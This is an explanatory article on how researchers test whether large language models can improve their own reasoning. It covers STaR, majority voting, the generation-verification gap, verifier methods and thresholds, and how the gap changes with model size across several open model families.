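# Can Large Language Models Improve Themselves at Reasoning? How It Is Tested and What the Tests Show

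## What does it mean for a language model to improve itself at reasoning?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its skill at arithmetic, logic or programming lies in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers usually raise that skill with outside help, such as solutions that people wrote, answer keys, or the output of a stronger model. Self-improvement means trying to raise it without some or all of that help. The model produces many answers, and developers select those that seem trustworthy based on a signal from the model itself, such as its rating of each answer or the agreement among its answers. They then use the selected answers in place of the help they left out.

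Self-improvement is appealing partly because it avoids the cost of obtaining checked answers, which are scarcer than questions. It could also extend to problems that nobody has solved, for which no answer key exists. But the model appears to learn from itself something it must already have known. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ask about a model that can supposedly correct itself, "why doesn't it simply offer the correct answer in its initial attempt?" Anyone who claims self-improvement has to answer this question, and the possible explanations range from a real gain in ability to a change in how the model writes its answers down. The early experiments used models with 6 to 540 billion parameters (weights). Most of the controlled evidence since then comes from open models, whose weights anyone can download, with 0.5 to 72 billion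 parameters.

### How a model answers, and how it learns

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampling program draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable token, a method called greedy decoding. Higher temperatures give more variety, so a model asked the same question 100 times can give many different answers.

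Models do better on multi-step problems when they write out intermediate steps before the final answer, a practice known as chain of thought. Changing the prompt can be enough to make them do this. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), step-by-step prompting raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 12.5% to 43.0% on grade-school word problems. The model's weights did not change, so the first score had badly understated what it could already do. The starting score in any later report of a gain might also understate the model's ability.

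Training changes a model's weights. After pretraining on a huge body of text, fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set, such as questions with worked solutions, and makes similar text more probable. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same question and shifts probability from the worse answer to the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model samples its own answers, a rule gives each one a number called the reward, and updates make answers with high rewards more probable and those with low rewards less probable. The base model is the model before the training under study. In many experiments, it has already had one round of fine-tuning to follow instructions.

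### The tests and the scores

Three sets of mathematics problems recur in this research because a program can check their final answers. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of word problems that take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic to solve. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, so each person gets 96/16 = 6 cookies. The standard split has 7,473 problems for training and 1,319 for testing.

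MATH is harder. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) collected 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. The problems cover seven subjects and five levels of difficulty, and each has a final answer in a marked box and a fixed format. The researchers also gave 20 of the problems to university students. One who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18.

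The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, or AIME, is one of the contests from which MATH draws, and researchers also use it as a separate test. The Mathematical Association of America gives contestants three hours to answer 15 questions, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer. The median score on both of the 2026 exams was 6 out of 15. The two exams held each year have only 30 questions in total, so a single question changes a model's score by more than three percentage points. The test has become too easy for the strongest models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reached 98.13% on Vals AI's *AIME* leaderboard in April 2026, and the firm no longer runs the benchmark on new models.

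Since answers vary from sample to sample, researchers score a model in several ways. Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled answer is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each independent try,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A problem solved 2% of the time has a pass@100 of 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. In practice, the true success rate p is unknown, and putting an estimate of it into this formula gives a figure that is too low on average. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) therefore draw n samples per problem, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The result is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain at least one correct answer.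 They average this share over problems.

A high pass@k does not show which answer a user should trust. Chen and colleagues' 12-billion-parameter programming model, Codex-S, solved 37.7% of 164 problems with one sample per problem. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 77.5% when tests were used to pick out a working program, but only 44.5% when the choice was based on the average probability the model had assigned to each program's tokens.

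Majority vote takes fewer resources and chooses the most frequent final answer among several samples, even if their reasoning differs. Suppose a family orders a $10 appetizer and four $20 entrees and tips 20%. If two sampled solutions arrive at $108 and a third forgets the appetizer and arrives at $96, the vote returns the correct answer, $108. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, found that a vote over 40 samples raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. The much weaker UL2, with 20 billion parameters, rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%. Voting works when correct solutions agree on an answer and the wrong ones are spread over many different answers. It almost certainly fails on the problem with a 2% success rate, because some wrong answer is likely to turn up more often than that.

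### Three kinds of self-improvement

Some methods leave the weights unchanged and use more computation on each question. The model samples several answers and a vote selects one, or it is given its own answer and asked to look for mistakes and try again. These methods help only on questions that get the extra computation, because the model itself stays the same.

Self-training improves the model by changing its weights. Developers collect the model's answers to a set of questions, keep those that match its most common answer or that it judges correct, and fine-tune it on them. A variant uses preference training, with the approved answer as the preferred one in each pair. *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning* (2025) traces these methods to the idea of turning the gains from voting or revision at answer time into gains from training.

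In reinforcement learning on a self-made reward, the model generates new answers at each step instead of training on a fixed set of approved ones. An answer may be rewarded for matching the model's current majority answer, for example, or according to how confident the model was in it. Because each update changes both the answers and the standard used to score them, a mistaken reward can reinforce itself.

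Recursive self-improvement is a separate question. It concerns AI agents, models that run programs and carry out long tasks, doing AI research and so helping to build their successors. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, point out that repeated optimisation alone does not establish it, because the gains must also make the system better at producing further gains. Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, describe a test of this research ability that Scale AI released in December 2026. Each of its 45 tasks has a working baseline and a best possible score, and an agent's result is the share of the gap between the baseline's score and the best possible score that it closes. For example, if the baseline solves 11% of problems and the agent reaches 74%, the agent has closed 63 of 89 percentage points, or 71% of the gap. The best of 13 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2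 Astra, closed an average of 29.7% of the gap across all tasks. The agents may run a validation script as often as they like, so their scores are not evidence about whether a model can learn from its own judgement.

### Where the information comes from

When interpreting a result, where a method gets its information about right and wrong matters more than how it updates the model. In a closed loop, the model being improved produces every judgement, reward and label itself. Oracle-supervised training uses known correct answers, called ground truth. A program can also check answers, for example by running code against tests, though somebody has to write the tests. Training on answers from a stronger model is called distillation, which is a useful comparison for self-improvement but not an example of it.

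In the earlier example, a model solves a problem 2% of the time, so about two of 100 sampled answers are right. Researchers can use an answer key to find those two and fine-tune the model on them, which strengthens solutions that a vote among the model's own answers would have discarded. The model wrote all of this training text, but the answer key used to select it came from outside the model.

Researchers often use the term more loosely than this. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a survey by Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), requires only that the process run repeatedly without continuing human annotation or correction, and allows teacher models, separate verifiers and reward models to take part. That definition is reasonable for automating training, but too broad for finding out whether the model had anything to teach itself, because the process can run without people and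 still get all its information about correctness from a better model.

The best-known early method of self-improvement relies on known correct answers, both to filter the model's reasoning and to give it hints. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) described *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner) as a technique that "lets a model improve itself by learning from its own generated reasoning". They prompted GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model, with a few worked examples and had it write reasoning and an answer for each training question. They kept the reasoning only if the answer was correct. For questions the model got wrong, they added the correct answer to the prompt as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and then removed the hint, as though the model had reached the answer unaided. They fine-tuned the original model on both sets of reasoning and repeated the cycle with the improved model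 until accuracy levelled off.

On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, STaR raised GPT-J's accuracy from 36.6% when prompted to 72.5%. Some of that gain came from training on the answer key. GPT-J fine-tuned on the same answers without any reasoning reached 60.0%, so the self-written reasoning accounts for about 12.5 of the 35.9 points. On GSM8K, GPT-J scored 3.1% when prompted, 5.8% after fine-tuning on answers and 10.7% with STaR. STaR's filter checks only the final answer, so a blind guess among five options passes one time in five, and the reasoning that came with it goes into the training data.

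Zelikman and colleagues also showed how close this filtering is to reinforcement learning. Up to some approximations, STaR increases the expected value of

J = Σᵢ 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ),

where ŷᵢ is the model's answer to question i, yᵢ is the answer in the key, and the term is 1 when they match and 0 otherwise. The formula makes the role of the source easy to see. Put the model's own majority answer in place of yᵢ and the loop closes, with the rest of the procedure intact. They suggested this substitution themselves, as a way to use questions that come without answers.

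Many later methods still rely on an answer key. The one in *Better, Faster* (2026) assumes ground-truth answers by default. When majority-vote labels replaced them, several Qwen2.5 models (an open family from Alibaba) did slightly worse, though the average gain was still 6.14%. *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) is a mixed case. It trains a classifier on a small set of labelled answers, which set the classifier's standard of correctness. The classifier then approves or rejects the model's solutions to a large pool of unlabelled questions.

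### Two papers with opposite titles

Later in 2022, Huang, Gu and colleagues introduced the closed version of the loop, which uses no answer key, in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*. They sampled 32 solutions from PaLM-540B for each training question, took the majority answer, and fine-tuned the model on every solution that reached it. People had still written the questions and the few worked examples in the prompt. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 73.5% with a single answer per question, and from 74.4% to 82.1% with a majority vote.

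Fine-tuning may have produced the first of these gains merely by making the model give its majority answer every time, since one answer after training was about as accurate as a vote had been before. That cannot explain why the vote itself improved. Accuracy also rose on test sets whose questions were not used in training, for instance from 79.0% to 82.8% on SVAMP, another collection of word problems. Practice on questions in the style of the test probably contributed to the gains. When the model trained on questions it had generated from ten real ones, its GSM8K scores reached only 66.2% and 78.1%, still well above where they started.

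Huang, Gu and colleagues also fine-tuned smaller PaLM models on the large model's solutions. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K rose from 5.0% to 33.4%, a larger gain than the large model's 17 points. But the smaller model learned from another model's solutions, which is distillation, so it would be misleading to call both results self-improvement.

A year later, Huang, Chen and colleagues argued that models could not correct their own reasoning. Without changing any weights, they gave each model (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2) one of its own answers and asked it to review that answer, then write a new one. Accuracy generally fell. They also showed that some earlier successes had relied on the correct answers to decide when to stop revising.

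The two results are compatible. Huang, Gu and colleagues drew their signal from agreement among many samples, and on the GSM8K training questions, answers with larger majorities were more likely to be right. Huang, Chen and colleagues tested whether a model could find the fault in a single answer by rereading it, and they also found that majority voting still raised accuracy. A model may therefore have usable information about which of its answers are correct but fail to produce it when asked. The generation-verification gap measures how much of this information the model has. It is the accuracy of the answers that the model's own checking favours, minus the accuracy of all its answers.

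## How do you measure whether a model has anything to learn from itself?

Fine-tuning a model on answers it approved and then retesting it doesn't reliably show whether its judgement was good, because the fine-tuning itself also affects the score. The score may rise because the model learned something incidental, such as how to lay out a final answer, or stay the same because the fine-tuning failed even though the judgement was good. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by measuring the generation-verification gap before any training, and several later studies use the same measure or a similar one.

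### From answers to a gap

The framework has four steps. The model first acts as the generator and samples many answers to each question. It then acts as the verifier and scores each answer without seeing the answer key. The scores become weights that set how much each answer counts. Finally, training moves the model towards the reweighted answers.

Let f(y | x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, s(x, y) the verifier's score for that answer, and w the rule that turns scores into weights. The reweighted version of the model is

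f_w(y | x) = f(y | x) · w(s(x, y)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities for each question add up to 1.

Different choices of w correspond to different kinds of training. If w is 1 for scores at or above a threshold and 0 below it, the reweighting is a filter, and the training step is fine-tuning on the answers that pass. If w(s) = exp(s/β), then f_w is the target distribution of reinforcement learning when the score is the reward and a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to where it started. With β = 0.5, an answer scoring 1 gets about 7.4 times the weight of an answer scoring 0, so low-scoring answers become rarer but do not disappear. Song and colleagues mostly used the filter.

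If J(f) is the model's average accuracy over all questions, then

gap = J(f_w) − J(f).

The verifier can also be a different model, and the gap then measures what that other model's judgement adds.

A model that is already 99% accurate can have a gap of at most one point, however well it judges its answers. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap. If A(x) is the accuracy on question x before filtering and A_w(x) the accuracy after it,

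relative gap = average over x of [A_w(x) − A(x)] / [1 − A(x)].

### One question, worked through

For a single question and a verifier that only approves or rejects, the gap has a simple form. Suppose the generator is right with probability p, and the verifier approves a share a of the correct answers and a share b of the wrong ones. An answer is both correct and approved with probability pa, and both wrong and approved with probability (1 − p)b. The accuracy of the approved answers is therefore pa / (pa + (1 − p)b), and subtracting p gives

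gap = p(1 − p)(a − b) / (pa + (1 − p)b).

The denominator is the share of all answers that the verifier approves, so it cannot be negative. The factor p(1 − p) is zero if the model always succeeds or always fails on the question. Otherwise, the sign of the gap depends on a − b. A verifier that approves 95% of correct answers adds nothing if it also approves 95% of wrong ones, and if b exceeds a, filtering lowers accuracy. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a and 1 − b separately, which shows whether a verifier falls short by rejecting correct answers or by approving wrong ones.

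Suppose a model gives 10 answers to a question and 4 are correct. The verifier passes 3 of the correct answers and 2 of the wrong ones, so 3 of the 5 remaining answers are correct. Accuracy rises from 40% to 60%. The gap is 20 points out of a possible 60, so the relative gap is one third.

If the model gets a question right 90% of the time and the verifier still has a = 3/4 and b = 1/3, then 108 of 120 answers are correct. The verifier passes 81 of these and 4 of the 12 wrong ones, so accuracy among the passed answers is 81/85, or 95.3%. The gap has fallen to 5.3 points, but the relative gap has risen to 53%.

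A weak model at 40% and a strong one at 90% would therefore rank in opposite orders on the two measures, even if they distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones equally well. A larger relative gap also does not by itself show better verification, because it rises with p when a and b are fixed. In practice, b tends to rise with p too, since stronger models make errors that are harder to spot. In Song and colleagues' results on GSM8K, the Qwen-1.5 models with 4 and 72 billion parameters have almost identical gaps under one verification method (4.85 and 4.84 points), but relative gaps of 9.75% and 19.01%.

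The relative gap also depends on whether you average the ratios or divide the averages. Over the two example questions, the relative gaps average 43%, but dividing the average gap (12.6 points) by the average room for improvement (35 points) gives 36%. The definition uses the average of the ratios. However, the published multiple-choice figures for Qwen-1.5 match the ratio of the averages to within rounding, while those for the written-out verification methods do not, so relative gaps are probably not comparable between these methods.

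Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, use a similar measure called verifier gain, which is the share of approved answers that are correct, minus the generator's accuracy. They tested it on 144 pairs of generator and verifier by resampling until the verifier approved an answer, and it predicted the improvement better with up to ten attempts than with three. But such a measure can mislead if it pools answers across questions. Suppose a generator gets one question right 40% of the time and another 90% of the time. A verifier approves 20% of the answers to the first and 80% of the answers to the second, whether or not they are correct, so its gain on each question is zero. Yet with equally many answers to each question, 80% of the approved answers are correct, compared with 65% overall, because the verifier approves more answers to the easier question. To avoid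 this problem when training a verifier with reinforcement learning, Shi and Jin (2025), in *Heimdall*, left out questions whose sampled answers were all correct or all wrong, since these could have taught the verifier to judge the question's difficulty instead of the solution.

### When a gap can turn into an improvement

Song and colleagues name three conditions for self-improvement, and the one-question formula covers two of them. The first is that the model's answers vary. Greedy decoding gives only one answer per question, so there is nothing to choose between. But variety is not enough if correct answers are very rare. On a problem the model gets right 2% of the time, the example verifier would raise accuracy only to 4.4%.

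The verification must also be informative. In the approve-or-reject case, this means that a exceeds b. For graded scores, it is enough for the weights to correlate positively with correctness on every question.

The last condition concerns the training itself, which must reproduce the filtered answers faithfully. If the trained model's accuracy is within ε of the filtered answers' accuracy, then

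improvement ≥ gap − ε.

If the gap is 20 points and 5 are lost in training, the model still improves by at least 15. Song and colleagues note that this loss, ε, is often small. A trained model can even score higher than the filtered answers, which happened in their experiments because the model had learned the required answer format.

### Four ways of asking for a verdict

The gap depends on both the model and the verification method, so Song and colleagues tried several methods. Multiple choice takes the least compute. They prompt the model to say whether a solution is correct, without writing any reasoning. The solution's score is the probability of the token "Correct" divided by the combined probability of "Correct" and "Incorrect".

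Two other methods use chain of thought. In one, the model justifies its judgement in up to 50 words and ends with a score from 1 to 10. In the other, it ends with a yes-or-no verdict. Every model examined gave 10 more often than any other score, so a useful threshold has to be near the top of the scale.

The fourth method is a tournament in which the model compares answers in pairs and the preferred answer in each pair advances, so five rounds cut the pool to 1/32 of its size. The order of the answers could bias these comparisons, but on average the models preferred the first answer only 56% of the time.

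These methods use partly different information. On GSM8K, multiple choice sharply raised or lowered accuracy on individual questions, while chain of thought made small improvements on most of them. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model, multiple choice and the two chain-of-thought methods each gave a gap of 2.1 to 2.5 points, and keeping only answers that passed all three raised the gap to 3.65. A small gap under one method is therefore weak evidence that the model has nothing to learn from itself.

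For multiple choice, the threshold can be a fixed score for all questions or a chosen quantile of each question's own scores. Song and colleagues report results at the thresholds that worked best, which nobody can find without an answer key. Most models had the same best threshold for a given method, which limits the advantage of using the answers to choose it, but someone without any correct answers might get a smaller gap.

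### What the design controls for, and what it costs

Song and colleagues tested seven model families: Qwen-1.5, Qwen-2 and Qwen-2.5 from Alibaba, Llama-2, Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 from Meta, and Yi-1.5 from 01.AI. The models had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. The tasks were GSM8K, MATH, trivia questions and small Sudoku puzzles. For each question, Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers at temperature 0.7 and verified each answer once. The prompts contained four worked examples, and each answer or verification was limited to 512 tokens.

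With 128 samples, the standard error of the accuracy on a single question is at most 4.4 percentage points, and averaging over all of GSM8K reduces it to about 0.1, so chance has little effect on the result. A filter that kept answers at random would have no gap on average, which makes zero the natural baseline.

Song and colleagues ran their main experiments on models that had only been pretrained. Fine-tuning to follow instructions can include rounds of self-improvement, as it did for Llama 3.1, and a model that has already learned from its own judgement may have less left to learn. When the researchers repeated some measurements on instruction-tuned models, the results were noisier. Using only pretrained models makes the comparison between sizes cleaner, but it doesn't show what happens in the models people actually use. A model without instruction tuning can also fail at verification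 because it does not follow the prompt, so the experiments may understate what small models know. For this reason, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) started from instruction-tuned models in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*.

Measuring the gap before training takes little compute and removes the effects of the training step, including the format gain. Format can still affect the gap, however. Under the yes-or-no prompt for GSM8K, the verifier is supposed to treat a solution as incorrect if it lacks the phrase "The answer is", and the grading counts a solution as correct only if it ends with the right answer. Part of a gap could therefore come from rejecting badly formatted solutions. The measurement also misses any benefit that spreads during training, for example if practice on easy problems helps with harder ones. Song and colleagues consider this possible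 but did not observe it.

### What short limits and single verdicts can hide

A limit of 512 tokens suits models that solve a school problem in a paragraph. Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before they answer, need far more. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports that Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model, scored 72.23% on basic mathematics with about 6,070 tokens per answer, and 53.48% under a limit of 1,024. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that a limit of 2,048 tokens cut Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on four harder benchmarks from 62.4% to 31.9%, and that 93.3% of its attempts reached the limit.

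A limit on output length can distort the gap in either direction. A solution that breaks off before its final answer is easy to reject, so the gap may be large even if the verifier checks no mathematics. A verifier limited to 50 words of justification may also miss errors it could find with more space, which would make the gap smaller. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Gains* that a fixed token limit made their most effective training method look like the most destructive one. They recommend recording how many answers hit the limit at each stage of training.

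Verifying each answer only once adds noise. In the example with a = 3/4 and b = 1/3, suppose the verifier gives three independent verdicts on each answer and the majority decides. Then a rises to 0.84, b falls to 0.26, and the gap grows from 20 to 28 points. Voting helps only if the verdicts on an answer vary. Song and colleagues sampled 64 yes-or-no verdicts per answer for Qwen-1.5 models on GSM8K, and for the larger models most answers received nearly the same verdict every time. A majority vote would have changed little for those models, because it can't correct a mistake the verifier makes every time.

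In other studies, querying the verifier several times per answer has helped. Qi and colleagues discarded answers on which the verdicts were split, and the remaining labels became more accurate as they required more agreement, partly because this removed difficult cases. Shi and Jin's Heimdall verifier judged solutions to AIME 2024 problems with 94.5% accuracy, and with 97.5% accuracy when up to 64 verdicts per solution were combined by vote.

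Longer reasoning probably improves verification more than repeated sampling does. Heimdall's accuracy rose from 62.5% as its responses grew longer in training, but that training rewarded verdicts that agreed with an answer key, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from length. *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tests how well models check difficult mathematical solutions step by step, offers a cleaner comparison. Letting OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B reason longer, without any training, raised its score from 59.7 to 70.9 on a scale that combines accuracy on correct and faulty steps. Sampling several short verifications in parallel did not bring a comparable gain.

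Reasoning models are also harder to assess because they often check their work before they finish answering. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions of 21 models for phrases such as "let me check". They found them in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1–2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models also gained almost nothing from a separate round of self-verification. If they have already corrected the errors they can detect, their gap can be near zero even though they are able to verify.

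However, Lu and colleagues' keyword count shows that the phrases are there, not that the checks work. They also found that verifiers tend to approve wrong answers that resemble their own, which would shrink the gap even if useful information remained. If self-checking has already used up the information, a better verification prompt will not help much. If the cause is instead a bias towards familiar reasoning, it might be possible to reduce it.

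### How other studies set up the comparison

A gap shows that a model's verdicts carry information, but it doesn't measure how much of the possible benefit a closed loop captures. To measure that, researchers compare the loop with the same training on correct answers. Qi and colleagues do this with logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) makes the same comparison for reinforcement learning with rewards based on the model's majority answer or its confidence.

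Scores also change by chance between evaluations. Xu and colleagues therefore include a frozen control, which is an untrained copy that goes through the same evaluations as the trained models. They also include a comparison with distillation. *Progress or Regress?* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2024) compares later rounds of training with the first, in which the model learns from the dataset's own solutions.

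| Study | Models | Tasks | Source of the signal | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Seven families, 0.5–72 billion parameters, mainly without instruction tuning | School and competition maths, trivia, Sudoku | The model's own verdicts; other models' verdicts in some tests | The same answers without filtering |
| Zhou and colleagues | 14 open instruction-tuned models, 2–72 billion, and GPT-4o | 12 benchmarks in maths, knowledge and language reasoning | Verdicts of each model on every model's answers | The same answers without filtering |
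| Lu and colleagues | 37 models, 0.5–72 billion, before and after post-training | Nine tasks, from logic puzzles to factual knowledge | Verdicts from the same model, its family or another family | Generator accuracy, and the other kinds of verifier |
| Wu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B | Everyday questions, maths, programming | Correct answers | The model after its first round of fine-tuning |
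| Qi and colleagues | Instruction-tuned Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 | Knights and Knaves, maths | The model's own verdicts | Training on correct answers (puzzles only) |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base in the main experiments | Competition maths | Majority vote or the model's confidence | Training on correct answers |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Competition maths | Correct answers, majority vote or a stronger model | A frozen control |

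Wu and colleagues describe their process as "without reliance on external signals", but, like STaR, it uses correct answers to select which of the model's outputs go into its training data.

Smaller differences in set-up can also change the measured gap. When a verifier rejects every answer to a question, there is no accuracy to calculate for the approved answers, so Zhou and colleagues use the generator's unfiltered accuracy. If a verification hits its token limit before reaching a verdict, they count it as half an approval. Lu and colleagues, who allow 8,192 tokens, discard outputs that contain no marked final answer. For a model that often hits its token limit, these rules could produce noticeably different gaps from the same answers.

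## Which models and tasks can be improved this way?

Song and colleagues found a positive generation-verification gap on grade-school mathematics in all 19 models they tested with more than a billion parameters, when the models reasoned in writing before judging. On trivia questions no model gained as much as one point, and on small Sudoku puzzles only a few of the largest models gained substantially. These models are an older generation, released in 2023 and 2024, and developers have since moved to models that reason at much greater length.

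### How the gap changes with size

The clearest pattern appears under chain-of-thought scoring. The table gives the GSM8K results when only solutions rated 8 or higher out of 10 count.

| Family | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Gap (points) | Relative gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5 | 0.5, 1.8, 4, 7, 14, 32, 72 | −0.01, 0.95, 2.14, 1.84, 1.69, 1.84, 2.47 | −0.13, 3.10, 6.92, 5.50, 8.00, 8.40, 14.96 |
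| Qwen-2 | 0.5, 1.5, 7, 72 | 0.64, 2.78, 1.97, 2.08 | 1.58, 9.96, 13.73, 14.34 |
| Llama-2 | 7, 13, 70 | 0.25, 0.97, 3.44 | 0.39, 1.79, 12.22 |
| Llama-3 | 8, 70 | 2.10, 2.59 | 6.16, 13.24 |
| Llama-3.1 | 8, 70 | 2.09, 2.71 | 7.02, 12.65 |
| Yi-1.5 | 6, 9, 34 | 1.88, 3.61, 2.86 | 6.60, 14.29, 16.69 |

The relative gap rises with model size in every family except Qwen-1.5, where it dips between 4 and 7 billion parameters. Song and colleagues relate it to pretraining computation, the number of arithmetic operations in pretraining, which grows with model size and the amount of training text. They report the same rise on MATH. The absolute gap has no such trend. It is largest at 1.5 billion parameters in Qwen-2 and at 9 billion in Yi-1.5.

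The relative gap rises partly because of how it is calculated. If all questions were equally hard, a verifier that approved 95% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones at every model size would have relative gaps of 4.7%, 8.4%, 12.5% and 13.3% at the accuracies of the four Qwen-2 models. These are not far from the measured values, so most of the curve above the smallest model can be explained without better verification. However, stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot, so a verifier has to improve just to keep its approval rates steady. The relative gap therefore probably shows that verification improves about as fast as generation, not faster.

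Song and colleagues conjecture that the relative gap is linear in the logarithm of computation, so every tenfold increase in computation would add the same number of percentage points. A developer could then use small models to predict how much a large one would gain from its own judgement. The evidence is thin, however. There are seven data points for Qwen-1.5, four for Qwen-2, and only two each for Llama-3 and Llama-3.1, which can't test the conjecture because a straight line fits any two points. The slopes also differ between families, so a line fitted to one family is a poor guide to another.

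The shape of the curve also depends on the cut-off. If the Qwen-2 models had all seen the same amount of text, the step from 7 to 72 billion parameters would be the largest increase in computation, yet it adds only 0.6 percentage points to the relative gap. With a cut-off of 9 instead of 8, the same step adds 5.6. Verifying each answer only once is another weakness. Averaging several verdicts would mainly help the smaller models, whose verdicts vary more, which might flatten the slope.

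The trend in Qwen-1.5 mostly held at sampling temperatures of 0.5 and 1. After instruction tuning, the relative gap rose with size in Llama-2, which has only three chat models, but not in Qwen-1.5 or Qwen-2.5.

### Can small models improve themselves?

Song and colleagues conclude that small models cannot improve themselves this way. They write that the gap is zero or negative under nearly all verification methods for Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2 with 0.5 billion parameters and for Llama-2 with 7 billion. Their detailed results on GSM8K, which cover eight combinations of method and threshold, support this only for Qwen-1.5 0.5B, whose gap is negative in six of the eight. The gap is positive in seven for Qwen-2 0.5B and never negative for Llama-2 7B.

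All three models have a gap close to zero under the chain-of-thought methods, between −0.02 and 0.72 points. But under multiple choice, which involves no written reasoning, Qwen-2 0.5B gained 3.39 points and Llama-2 7B gained 2.20 when the filter kept the highest-scoring fifth of each question's answers. These models may have some information about which answers are right without being able to write a useful critique. The results support only the narrower claim that the smallest models of this period gained little from written self-verification on GSM8K, although Qi and colleagues later found a size threshold on logic puzzles too.

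Multiple choice can also fail in much larger models. Under the same filter, Qwen-1.5 lost 5.61 points at 14 billion parameters and 1.98 at 32 billion, although the 7-billion and 72-billion versions gained. A developer who tried only this method would wrongly conclude that the 14-billion model could not improve itself, since chain of thought gives it a gap of about 1.7 to 2 points.

### Thresholds and combined verdicts

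The choice of threshold can matter as much as the choice of method. Qwen-2 0.5B gained 3.39 points when the filter kept the top fifth of answers to each question, but lost 6.59 when the filter used a fixed cutoff of 0.8 for all questions. Llama-3.1 8B gained 4.68 points when the filter kept the top 30%, but lost 2.25 with a fixed cutoff of 0.7. Keeping a share of each question's answers uses only their ranking, so it can work even when the model's scores are generally too high or too low.

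As the filter becomes stricter, the gap under multiple choice first grows and then shrinks. In a tournament, each round tends to add less than the one before, because the wrong answers that survive are the ones the verifier tends to choose. Under chain-of-thought scoring, the gap usually keeps growing as the threshold rises to the top of the scale, though for Qwen-1.5 7B it fell from 1.84 to 0.70 points when the threshold moved from 8 to 9. Song and colleagues suggest finding a threshold on a small model and reusing it on a large one, since most models had similar best values. They do not expect a threshold to carry over between tasks.

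The methods disagree because their scores contain different errors. For Qwen-1.5 7B, the correlations between the scores were generally low, and the highest were between variants of the same method. Some disagreement is expected, because a model can't work through intermediate steps when its verdict is read directly from token probabilities, but it can make a mistake in any step of a written verdict.

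Because the methods disagree, it is useful to combine them by keeping only the answers that pass all of them. The verifier in the earlier example approves three quarters of correct answers and a third of wrong ones, on a question the model gets right 40% of the time. Adding a second verifier with the same rates and independent errors would raise the gap from 20 to 37 points, because only a ninth of the wrong answers would pass both. The errors of real methods overlap more than this. For Qwen-2 1.5B, combining multiple choice (a gap of 5.27 points) with chain-of-thought scoring (2.78) still gave a gap of 7.68, almost the sum. But for Qwen-2 7B, adding both chain-of-thought methods to multiple choice raised the gap only from 4.66 to 5.46.

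Extra filters don't always help. For Llama-3.1 8B, combining all three methods gave a gap of 2.96 points, less than the 4.34 from multiple choice alone. For Qwen-1.5 14B, combining two working methods with a bad one gave a gap of −5.60. Each method is therefore worth checking separately before combining them, which requires at least a few questions with known answers.

### Stronger verifiers and stronger generators

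When a model checks its own answers, increasing its size changes both the generator and the verifier. To separate the two effects, Song and colleagues paired each generator with each verifier within the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families. The gap grew with the verifier's pre-training computation when the generator was fixed, and shrank as the generator got larger when the verifier was fixed. These opposing effects help explain why the absolute gap in self-verification has no clear trend. They also limit how far a small model can supervise a large one, since the gap in such pairs was not always positive.

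Zhou and colleagues found the same effect of stronger generators in 14 open models and GPT-4o. They traced it to wrong answers, which verifiers rejected far less often as generators improved, while approving only slightly more of the correct ones. When GPT-4o filtered the answers, the accuracy gap between Google's Gemma 2 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters shrank by 75.7%, because the smaller model's mistakes were easier to remove.

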